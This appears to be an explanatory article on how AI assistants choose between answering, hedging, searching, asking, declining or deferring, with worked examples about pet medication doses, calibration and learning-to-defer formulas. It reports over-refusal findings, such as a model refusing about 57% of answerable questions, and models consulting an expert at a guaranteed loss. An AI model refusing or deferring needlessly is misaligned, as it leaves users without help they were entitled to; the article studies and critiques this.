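# When an AI assistant should answer, hedge, look things up or decline, and how people respond

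## What can an assistant do instead of answering?

Most AI assistants, programs that reply to questions in ordinary language, now run on a large language model, a system that learned to write by predicting text. Some of their replies are wrong, and these tend to read as smoothly as the right ones. When an assistant may be wrong, it can still answer, or it can admit doubt, look for evidence, ask the user a question, decline, or pass the case to a person. The best choice depends partly on how often the model is right and partly on what the user does next. For example, users may ignore a warning, or turn to a worse source after a refusal.

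### One question, six replies

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether language models hold back when they should, gives the example of a dog owner who asks, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" Prednisone is a steroid, and the prescription sets the dose per kilogram of body weight, but the owner hasn't said how much the dog weighs. A 10 kg dog would get 50 mg and a 30 kg dog would get 150 mg, so an assistant can't work out the dose without the weight. (The 5 mg/kg figure belongs to the example, and nobody should use it to dose a real dog.)

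| Action | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| Answer | "Give her 50 mg." |
| Hedge | "Probably 50 mg, but I'm assuming she weighs about 10 kg." |
| Retrieve | "This leaflet, linked here, explains that you multiply the prescribed figure by her weight." |
| Ask | "How much does she weigh?" |
| Decline | "I can't tell you how much to give her." |
| Defer | "I've sent your question to the vet who wrote the prescription. She will reply with the dose." |

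The plain answer relies on a guess about the dog's weight without saying so. Hedging means giving an answer with a statement of doubt, which can be words, a number or a label. "I'm about 60% sure" is a hedge, and so is a "low confidence" tag beside the dose. The hedge in the table is better than most because it states the assumption about weight, so an owner with a 30 kg dog can see that it doesn't fit.

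Retrieval means searching documents or the web before answering, usually with sources shown, as when the assistant links the leaflet. It helps only a little with this question. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a search cannot repair a request that leaves the user's intent unclear. A search also cannot supply the dog's missing weight, unless the assistant can open the dog's veterinary record.

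An assistant can ask the user for a missing fact, since the user is the one person likely to know it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs a model to ask only when a question has at least two plausible readings that lead to different answers, and the model can reliably give each answer. A dog's missing weight is a similar case, because the answer is easy to give for any particular weight. As Lin and colleagues also note, questions about things the user doesn't know use up patience and settle nothing. For example, an owner can weigh a dog but probably can't say how healthy her liver is.

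Abstention means withholding a definite answer because it may be wrong, and its two forms are declining and deferral. An assistant that declines gives no answer and leaves the user to decide what to do next. "I can't tell you, ask your vet" is still a decline, because the owner has to contact the vet and may not do it. An assistant that defers also gives no answer, but it passes the case to a particular person, such as the vet, who must decide. Asking the user a question differs from both because the assistant keeps the case and expects to answer soon.

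### Doubt and harm are different reasons to hold back

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the standard survey of the subject, examines abstention in terms of the query, the model and human values. It turns these into three scores between 0 and 1, which measure how far anybody could answer the query as it stands, how confident the model is in its draft reply, and how well the query and reply fit with human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, the designer picks a rule that combines the scores.

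The dog question does badly on the query score but might do well on the confidence score, since a model's confidence that five times ten is fifty can be very high. This is one reason to keep the two scores separate.

The human-values score belongs to a different decision, which is whether to refuse a harmful request. If someone asks how much of the drug would kill a neighbour's dog, the assistant should refuse even if it can work out the correct figure. Better knowledge should make a model abstain less often because it is unsure, but it gives no reason to refuse fewer harmful requests. This discussion covers only abstention due to doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues make the same distinction, separating their questions from refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. Users can't always tell the two apart, though, because "I can't help with that" fits either case.

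Researchers also use the word "abstention" more broadly than the definition above. Wen and colleagues treat it as a spectrum that includes "partial abstention", in which the assistant declines to answer but then offers a guess anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues also count expressions of uncertainty and caveats, so most good hedges would count as abstentions in their study. Two studies can therefore report quite different abstention rates for the same behaviour.

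### Coverage against accuracy

An assistant that withholds the answers it is least confident in will make fewer mistakes, but it will also answer fewer questions. The table shows this with ten invented questions about pets' medicines. The assistant drafts an answer to each question and rates its confidence in it. The last two columns of each row show the result if the assistant answers every question down to that row and withholds its answers to the rest.

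| Rank | Confidence | Draft answer | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | right | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | right | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 92% | right | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 90% | right | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 85% | wrong | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 80% | right | 60% | 83% |
| 7 | 75% | right | 70% | 86% |
| 8 | 70% | wrong | 80% | 75% |
| 9 | 60% | wrong | 90% | 67% |
| 10 | 55% | wrong | 100% | 60% |

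Coverage is the share of questions that the assistant answers instead of abstaining. Selective accuracy, which Wen and colleagues list as "reliable accuracy", is the share of those answers that are correct. An assistant that stops after row 4 has a selective accuracy of 100% but a coverage of only 40%, and it withholds the correct answers in rows 6 and 7. If it answers every question, its coverage rises to 100% and its selective accuracy falls to 60%.

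*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) observes that lowering the confidence threshold always raises coverage or leaves it unchanged, and usually raises the error rate. But between rows 5 and 7, coverage and accuracy both rise, because a wrong answer happened to be ranked high in confidence.

Neither figure means much alone. A system that never answers makes no mistakes, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that its error rate is then undefined. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a less extreme case, a test in which an older Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, had the lowest rate of invented facts among the questions it attempted but refused about 57% of the questions it should have answered.

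Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If it gives a hundred answers with 70% confidence, about seventy should be correct. In the same ten rows, the average confidence is 80% but only 60% of the answers are right, so the assistant is overconfident. *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) uses a common measure called the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the ten answers are split into two bins of five, the upper bin has 92% average confidence and 80% accuracy, and the lower bin has 68% and 40%. The gaps are 12 and 28 points, so the error is 20 points.

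Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 22 of them, or 92%. This figure is the area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of discrimination. So the assistant discriminates well but is poorly calibrated. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence reduces the calibration error to 8 points but doesn't change the ranking, so every figure in the last two columns stays the same.

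An assistant that hedges with a number needs to be well calibrated, because the owner will take "80%" to mean that such answers are right about 80% of the time. To choose which answers to withhold, it mostly needs discrimination, the ability to tell which of its answers are more likely to be wrong.

### How people respond to warnings

Suppose the assistant now gives all ten answers and adds "please check this" to the five it is least sure of, rows 6 to 10. Three of those five are wrong, so the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are justified, is 60%.

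*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) separates two responses to a system like this. Compliance means acting on a warning, as when the owner sees the note and rings the vet. Reliance means carrying on as if all is well when there is no warning, as when the owner sees no note and measures out the tablets. Compliance leads to a needless phone call in rows 6 and 7. Reliance does the damage in row 5, where the answer is wrong and comes with no warning. Writers on AI often use "reliance" for any kind of dependence on a machine. "Following" is a better word for that, and using it reserves "reliance" for the narrower meaning.

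A detector's positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that are justified, depends heavily on how common errors are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 400 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so 89% of its warnings are justified. If the model improves until only 50 in 1,000 are wrong, the same detector flags 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, and only 30% of its warnings are justified. Improving a model can therefore raise the share of warnings that are false, which can lead to alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings after too many of them.

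The override rate is the share of alerts that users dismiss without following them. If doctors dismiss 90 of 100 drug alerts, the rate is 90%, which may be sensible if those 90 alerts were pointless. The rate at which people overrule an AI's advice is just as hard to interpret on its own. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total override rate of 30.5%. They therefore rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, which suggests they could barely tell the two apart.

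Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available evidence contradicts it. The dog owner shows this bias by giving 50 mg even though the label on the bottle states another dose. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes an older definition that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a commission error when they do something wrong because they followed its output.

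### What counts as using each action well

Appropriate use means following the system when it is right, and checking or overruling it when it is wrong. Researchers who know the correct answers can use this definition to assess people's choices, but it is nearly useless as advice to users, who don't know when the system is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is clearly sensible, but under this outcome-based definition it counts as a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person followed whichever party was more likely to be right, given what anyone could have known at the time.

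*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, tends towards the opposite view. It says that someone who accepts everything from an accurate system may get good results but is merely going along with it. Fok and Weld's test seems fairer for judging a person's decision, but the outcome still has to count when judging how well an assistant and its users do together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people used the advice appropriately, judged by outcome, in about 64% of trials, while always following it would have scored 75%.

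How the owner should respond depends on what the assistant does. If it answers plainly, the owner should give the dose if it is correct and hold off if it doesn't suit a 30 kg dog. If it hedges, the owner should check the answer as carefully as the stakes warrant, without ignoring the doubt or discarding a good answer because of it. If it asks a question, the owner should answer accurately, which may mean weighing the dog.

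Retrieval is useful when the owner opens the source that the decision rests on, here the prescription label, and reads the relevant line. The owner doesn't need to open every source. Fok and Weld argue that supporting material helps only to the extent that it makes an answer easy to check. They reviewed 29 tasks from earlier studies in which an AI explained its advice. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three the benefit may have come from the advice and confidence scores without the explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves while arguing for their theory, so the real split may be less clear. Opening a source also doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes participants who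 followed the software even after looking at enough information to see that it was wrong.

After an assistant declines to answer, users do well to find competent help, such as a vet or a pharmacist, rather than guess or try other chatbots until one gives a dose. Users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a refusal helped them. The 599 participants in an experiment by Nahar and colleagues were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

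The standard for a deferral is that the person who receives the case decides at least as well as they would have alone, but they may still decide badly. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine a model that is poor at spotting an unpigmented form of melanoma, a skin cancer, and hands such cases to a doctor who is even worse at it. The doctor may do everything properly, but handing over the case was still a mistake.

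### Why the older evidence comes from clinics and cockpits

Pilots and doctors worked with machines that warn and advise long before chatbots. Randle, Larsen and Williams wrote for NASA about cockpit alerting systems in *Some Human Factors Issues* (1980). The study of automation bias grew out of aviation and healthcare because both fields relied on automated tools early.

Those settings differ from a chat window because the users have training, they repeat the same task, and somebody usually knows how often the machine errs. The experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues reproduced these conditions on a small scale. Sixty students each searched blurred grids of digits for a 3 over 280 trials. In 200 of the trials, a red or green cue appeared first, with a fixed error rate for each colour. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, so each saw the cue succeed or fail 200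 times. By contrast, the dog owner asks once, has no training, and may never find out whether the dose was correct.

The form of the advice differs too. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), even the wave of studies on AI advice that began around 2020 mostly used models that output a single label. A chatbot writes paragraphs in which one sentence can be right and the next wrong, so the older findings may apply less well to chatbots. Sánchez's review of trials of AI support for doctors, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), found gains in narrow detection tasks such as reading mammograms. Its only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis tested GPT-4, now an old model. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%.

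## When is it better to search, decline or hand over than to answer?

An assistant that knows roughly how likely it is to be right can estimate the value of answering, searching, declining or handing over, and choose the action with the highest value. The calculation is simple, but the numbers it needs are hard to find because several depend on the user or on the expert who would take over the case.

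### The threshold for answering

Score a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −w and a decline 0. The penalty w compares the harm of a wrong answer with the good of a right one, so w = 3 means that one mistake cancels out three correct answers. If the assistant has a chance p of being right, its average score from answering is

p − w(1 − p) = (1 + w)p − w

Answering beats declining when p, the assistant's chance of being right, is greater than w/(1 + w), where w is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of 1 lowers the cutoff to 50%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

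If mistakes carry no penalty, the confidence cutoff is zero and any guess is worth making. Most tests of language models work this way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose putting a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes, which makes t the break-even point. (Their examples pair a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of assistants that search a collection of documents, uses a penalty of 4, so an assistant should answer if it is at least 80% confident.

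The rule is older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject a doubtful case instead of classifying it. In the usual version, an error carries a penalty of 1, a rejection carries a fixed penalty c, and a correct classification carries none. The system should then classify a case only if it is at least 1 − c confident (summarised in Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*). In the points version, a wrong answer scores 1 + w points less than a right one and a decline scores 1 point less, so c = 1/(1 + w). With w = 3, c is 0.25 and the cutoff is 75% again.

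Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system rejects at each cutoff. Suppose lowering the cutoff from 80% to 79% lets through 100 more answers. Each has about a 20% chance of being wrong, so they add about 20 errors. If the probabilities are accurate, adding up the errors from each step gives the total without anyone checking the answers.

The cutoff applies to each question separately. An assistant with a 75% cutoff also gives answers it is 95% sure of, so its selective accuracy should be at least 75% and will usually be higher. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives this guarantee only for a model that applies the cutoff exactly and whose confidence matches its true chance of being right.

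### Adding the other actions

Searching changes the assistant's chance of being right, but it takes time and computing. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −w, searching and then answering is worth r − w(1 − r) − s, where r is the assistant's accuracy after the search and s is the penalty for the delay and computing. Handing the case to a person is worth h − w(1 − h) − d, where h is the probability that the person is right and d is the penalty for their working time and the wait.

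Suppose an owner asks an AI assistant whether her dog can have its new tablets with food. A right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. The assistant is 70% likely to be right. Reading the leaflet first would raise this to 90% but subtract 0.1 points. The vet would be right 95% of the time, but her time and the owner's wait would subtract 0.5 points.

| Action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
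| Answer | 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Search, then answer | 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Defer to the vet | 0.95 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.5 | 0.3 |

Searching is the best option here, even though the vet is more accurate, because her time is expensive. Even if she never made a mistake, deferring to her would only be worth 0.5, the same as searching. The value of deferring is also sensitive to small changes in her accuracy. If she is right 85% of the time instead of 95%, it drops to −0.1, and the assistant would do better to decline. Deferring is better than declining only if she is right more than 87.5% of the time.

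The value of a hedge depends on what users do with it. Let k be the share of users who check the answer when the assistant says it is unsure. Suppose that checking gets them to 90% accuracy and costs 0.2, so each of them scores 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. The rest follow the answer as if it had come without a warning, and score −0.2. The average is

0.4k − 0.2(1 − k) = 0.6k − 0.2

so a hedge beats declining only if more than a third of users check. It beats the vet only if more than five sixths do, and it can't beat the search at all. (Some users might discard the answer instead, which would count as a decline and score 0.) The real size of k is a matter for experiments with users.

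Hedging can also waste people's time. If the assistant is 95% sure, a plain answer is worth 0.8. Even a perfect check would raise that only to 1, and the time spent checking would cancel the gain.

The search in the table is worth more than 0.5 if the assistant can still abstain afterwards. Suppose that four searches in five find a clear passage, after which the assistant is right 97.5% of the time, and that the fifth finds nothing useful, after which it is right 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 90%. But if it declines when the search finds nothing useful, the strategy is worth 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.62. If it passes those cases to the vet instead, and she is still right on 95% of them, the strategy is worth 0.68. It is therefore often better to search first and defer if the search fails than to choose only one of the two.

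Asking the user a question works in much the same way. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots that can ask a person about an unclear instruction, derives that asking is best when the reply would reduce the expected loss from the decision by more than the penalty for asking, allowing for the chance that the robot still decides wrongly after the reply. The expert can also be another machine. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a cheap model that passes a question to a larger one when its answer is uncertain, and the larger model can pass it on to a human.

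Lin and colleagues point out that when an assistant acts as well as talks, handing over is worth most before the assistant commits to anything, and may be worth less as the side effects of its actions build up. A person can easily correct a draft order for tablets, but can do much less once the order has gone out.

### Who should do the sums?

A language model could in principle weigh these values itself. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model could answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert of stated accuracy for a stated deduction from its score. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so the best rule was to consult when the model's confidence was below the expert's accuracy minus the deduction.

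In the condition with the largest penalty for consulting the expert, a correct answer from the expert scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model scored 0. Consulting was therefore a mistake regardless of how likely either was to be right. All seven models still consulted the expert, in 21% to 94% of trials depending on the model.

In a separate test, eight models could answer trivia questions or request an answer from another model. When the researchers kept both answers fixed and had a simple program choose between them by expected score, scores rose by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question. The program did just as well using each model's overall accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, which suggests that most of the gain came from accounting for the points each choice could lose.

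Putting the expected scores into the prompt was less successful. It helped the models choose correctly in purely numerical exercises, but when three of them answered real science questions, a table of scores lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points in one setting. The models in the main experiment were fairly small and ran with reasoning off, so stronger ones may do better. Still, a designer who knows how to score each outcome has good reason to do the calculation outside the model.

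### Learning to defer

The vet's 95% is an average, and she will be better at some questions than others. Learning to defer is a way of training a model on its own errors and the person's together, so that it hands over the cases where the person does better. Madras and colleagues introduced the method. With plain signs, as Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, write it, the quantity to minimise is

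L = Σᵢ [ (1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (person's loss on case i + γ) ]

A loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The switch sᵢ is 0 if the model decides case i and 1 if it hands the case over. The fixed penalty γ is added for each handover and has the same role as d. Training adjusts the model's predictions and the switch to minimize the total. It can't adjust the person, whose past decisions enter the formula as data.

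Madras and colleagues prove that learning to defer reduces to ordinary learning with a reject option if the person's loss is the same on every case. The person's loss and the penalty for deferring then add up to a constant, which is the fixed penalty for rejection in Chow's rule. Learning to defer can therefore improve on a confidence threshold only if the person is better at some cases than at others.

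Mozannar and Sontag study a simpler version that just counts the errors of the whole system. They show that the best policy is to defer when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. No efficient method can minimise the error count directly, so they train on a substitute. The model spreads its probability over the possible answers plus one extra option, "defer", and its loss on each training case is

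−log q(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log q(defer)

where q is the probability that the model gives to each option. The first term rewards the model for favouring the correct answer. The second also rewards it for favouring "defer", but only on cases that the person got right. Take a case where the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the person has a 95% chance. An ideally trained model would put 0.7/1.95, or 36%, on its best answer and 0.95/1.95, or 49%, on deferring, so it would defer.

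Such a system can hand over cases that are easy for the model. If the model is 90% likely to be right and the person 99%, deferring is better unless the fee outweighs the gain. If the model is 60% likely to be right and the person 50%, the model should answer despite its low confidence. Lin and colleagues stress this difference from Chow's rule, which always rejects the most uncertain cases. In the scoring used above, the assistant should defer rather than answer when p is below h − d/(1 + w), which is 82.5% for the vet. An assistant that is 80% sure should therefore pass the question on if it can't search, even though it is confident enough to answer rather than decline.

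Joint training adds another reason to hand over. If a model has limited capacity, training can leave the cases that the person handles well to that person and fit the model to the rest. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with a model that can only separate two classes with a straight line. The data come from two groups, and no single line works for both, but the person classifies the larger group perfectly. A model trained alone learns a compromise line that fits neither group well. The best system hands the larger group to the person and fits its line to the smaller one.

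They ran 200 simulations of a similar set-up. On average, joint training did 6.4 percentage points better than training the model alone and then comparing its confidence with the person's. But this held only for a version in which the model was no longer trained to answer the cases the person got right. With the standard loss shown above, joint training did no better than comparing confidences.

Their test with human labels used small photographs of ten kinds of object and a simulated annotator who was right about 95% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for the comparison of confidences. However, it handed over 48% of the images instead of 21%, or about 23 extra handovers for each error avoided. Under the scoring in the vet example, avoiding one error gains 4 points and 23 handovers lose more than 11, so the less accurate system would be the better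 choice. The jointly trained system can include a penalty for each handover, and would then presumably defer less often. A gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a deferral system is worth having until someone has decided how much to penalize handovers.

### What the formulas take for granted

The scoring rule needs a value for w, which is often unknown. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes exercises in which a model must identify that a loss value is missing before it decides. In one example, an event has a 30% chance of occurring. If a needless action carries a loss of 20 and a missed event a loss of 80, the expected loss is 14 for acting and 24 for holding back, so it is better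 to act. If either loss value is missing, the 30% probability is not enough to decide whether to act.

In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how serious a failure would be on each of 15,000 questions. They showed language models four questions at a time and asked which failure would have the greatest consequences and which the least. They then turned the choices into a numerical scale and compared some of the choices with human judgements. This seems a sensible way to rank mistakes, but it is weaker as a measure of how a bad mistake compares with a good answer, because the judges only compared failures with each other.

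The penalties affected how the models ranked. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62%, but Gemini had the higher utility score, 0.82 against 0.73. It avoided more of the heavily penalised errors and more often held back on questions with no definite answer. Those questions made up half of the test, which favours a cautious model.

Another assumption is that a decline scores 0. Lei and colleagues instead subtract C points for refusing a question that the model could have answered, since the user then has to look for help elsewhere. The assistant should now answer when p is at least (w − C)/(1 + w). If a decline scores −0.4 in the example about tablets, the cutoff falls from 75% to 65%, and the plain answer, at −0.2, becomes better than declining. With their main setting of C = 2, a model should always guess if the penalty for an error is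 2 or less.

Whether declining is better than answering depends on what users do next. Suppose that when the assistant declines, some owners turn to a website that is right 60% of the time. Their average score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6. If more than a third of owners do this and the others come to no harm, declining is worse on average than giving the doubtful answer.

Applying a cutoff of w/(1 + w) directly requires calibrated confidence. In the example of ten invented questions about pets' medicines, the assistant's confidence ran from 98% down to 55%. With w = 3, it answers only above 75%, so it gives six answers, five right and one wrong, and scores 2. A cutoff of 90% would have scored 4, because the assistant was overconfident. A designer with enough marked answers from the past can avoid this problem by picking the cutoff that scored best on them, though a different penalty would then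 need a different cutoff.

Handing over a case also requires someone with time to review it. In Leitão and colleagues' example of fraud detection, analysts can review perhaps 5% of purchases. If one analyst is better than everyone else at judging every purchase, a rule applied to each case separately would send them all to her. One remedy is to raise d until the staff can handle the number of handovers, so that they receive only the cases with the most to gain. Lei and colleagues justify their penalty for refusals similarly, as equivalent to a limited budget for follow-up requests.

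Training data are a further problem, because learning to defer needs the person's decision on every training case, but fraud analysts see only the purchases that the existing system found difficult. Mozannar and Sontag suggest predicting the missing decisions from the recorded ones, but Leitão and colleagues say this will fail when the recorded cases are not a random sample. They also warn that a model that has specialised in the cases it keeps can't advise the person about the deferred ones or take over if the analysts are away. Joint training therefore suits a clinic poorly if it wants a second opinion from the same model. Researchers have taken up some of these points since 2022. For instance, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method for handling missing expert labels and controlling workload.

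The most doubtful assumption is that h, the person's accuracy, stays the same when the AI defers. One reason it might not is that the AI may hand over harder questions than average. A vet who is right 95% of the time overall might be right on 98% of the easy four fifths of questions and 83% of the hard fifth. If the assistant defers only the hard ones, deferral is worth −0.18 instead of 0.3. Learning to defer can handle this because it uses the person's record case by case.

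Learning to defer, which trains a model to hand some cases to a person, can't account for changes in that person's behaviour. Madras and colleagues treat the decision-maker as a fixed function and, for lack of real decisions, simulated one by training a second network with extra information. Mozannar and Sontag drew their annotator's answers from labels that people had given earlier. Nobody in either study received a case that a model had just handed over. The results therefore show that the mathematics works, but only experiments with professionals can measure whether real experts would stay as accurate.

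### Can one threshold suit everybody?

One objection to the threshold rule is that users have different stakes. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure of a fact about a drug. For someone settling a quiz question, the penalty for a wrong answer, w, might be 0.5, which makes answering worth 0.55. For someone about to give the drug to a child, w might be 9, which makes it worth −2. A cutoff of 75% would withhold a useful answer from the first user, and a cutoff of 60% would give the second user a dangerous one.

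Kalai and colleagues reply that the trouble comes from leaving the threshold unstated. If the prompt includes it, one model can in theory be the best at every threshold, because it only has to compare its confidence with that number. Others have doubted that training can produce such a model. According to He and colleagues, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained separate models for separate penalties and argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk. An earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds had failed because the model behaved the same way whatever threshold the prompt gave.

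He and colleagues trace that failure to how the training method adjusts scores. The method scores several attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's spread. Suppose half the attempts are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the scores are +1 and −1, the average is 0 and the spread is 1, so the model receives signals of +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the scores are +1 and −9, the average is −4 and the spread is 5, so the signals are again +1 and −1. Dividing by the spread removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. Groups that mixed right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would have preserved some of the difference, but they were rare.

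They removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards as training went on, to keep it stable. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, a single small model trained this way went from abstaining about 19% of the time to about 49%, and its accuracy when it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

This rebuts the claim that one model can't do it, but users don't yet get the reliability stated in the prompt, because 81% is well short of 90%. The shortfall was far worse on one set of hard factual questions, where the model could answer fewer than 5% correctly and missed its targets by 38 percentage points on average. A parent who asked for 90% reliability on such questions would be badly misled.

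Another option is to let the user set the threshold. The assistant gives its answer with a calibrated probability, and the quiz player and the parent each decide whether 70% is good enough. The assistant can do this without a value for w. But the parent has to know that her own cutoff is nearer 90%, and act on it when a fluent answer is already on the screen.

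## Can a model tell when it is likely to be wrong, and does it act on that?

To apply a 75% cutoff, an assistant needs an estimate of its own chance of being right. Designers can get one from the probabilities a model assigns to words, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, the confidence it states, or its internal activity. All of these do better than chance but have trouble detecting mistakes that a model makes every time. A model may also guess even when there is good reason to doubt its answer.

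### Word probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it picked gives the probability of the whole answer, so a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a probability of about 0.68. The model already computes the token probabilities, so using them as a signal takes almost no extra computation, though some companies don't show them to customers.

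The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the wording as well as the fact. Long answers tend to have lower probabilities than short ones, and the probability of one fact is spread over all the ways of stating it. Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on such questions if the format was right. For open questions, they showed the model its own draft answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "True" as its confidence.

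Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can worsen a model's calibration. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, rewards it for matching how often things occur, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this should leave it roughly calibrated. Post-training has other aims. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows expected calibration error on one multiple-choice test rising from 0.7 points before post-training to 7.4 points after it. Even a well-trained predictor may also give a mistake a high probability if the training text often repeats it.

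### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses its words, and see whether its answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times to give Adam Kalai's birthday if it knew it. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. Their method samples perhaps ten answers and has a language model check which of them imply each other. It puts answers with the same meaning in one group and calculates

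H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. H is zero if every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers scatter. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times.

| Wording | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 4 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |

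Treating the four wordings as four different answers gives an entropy of 1.85 bits, which looks like serious doubt. Grouping them by meaning leaves two groups, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 3.32 bits. The three birthdays give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three answers.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning and 0.70 for the "is this true?" method. The models are now old, but the reason for grouping answers by meaning still applies.

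The method requires generating ten answers instead of one, then comparing them. A long reply takes even more computation, because the method has to break it into separate claims and test each one.

If the model wrongly says "Sydney" all ten times, the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. The method can also raise a false alarm when a question has many correct answers. "Name an Australian city" might get ten different answers, all of them right.

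### Confidence in words and numbers

The easiest way to judge whether a model is likely to be wrong is to read what it writes about its own confidence, which doesn't require access to its probabilities. But unprompted hedges are a poor guide. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers without a hedge, 40.2% were wrong, so the absence of a hedge was only weak evidence that an answer was right. The area under the ROC curve was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

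The models did no better when a question didn't make clear what it referred to. They answered 471 such questions instead of asking what the user meant, and 52% of those answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers first stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. A dog owner who left out the dog's weight would therefore be unlikely to learn that the assistant had assumed one.

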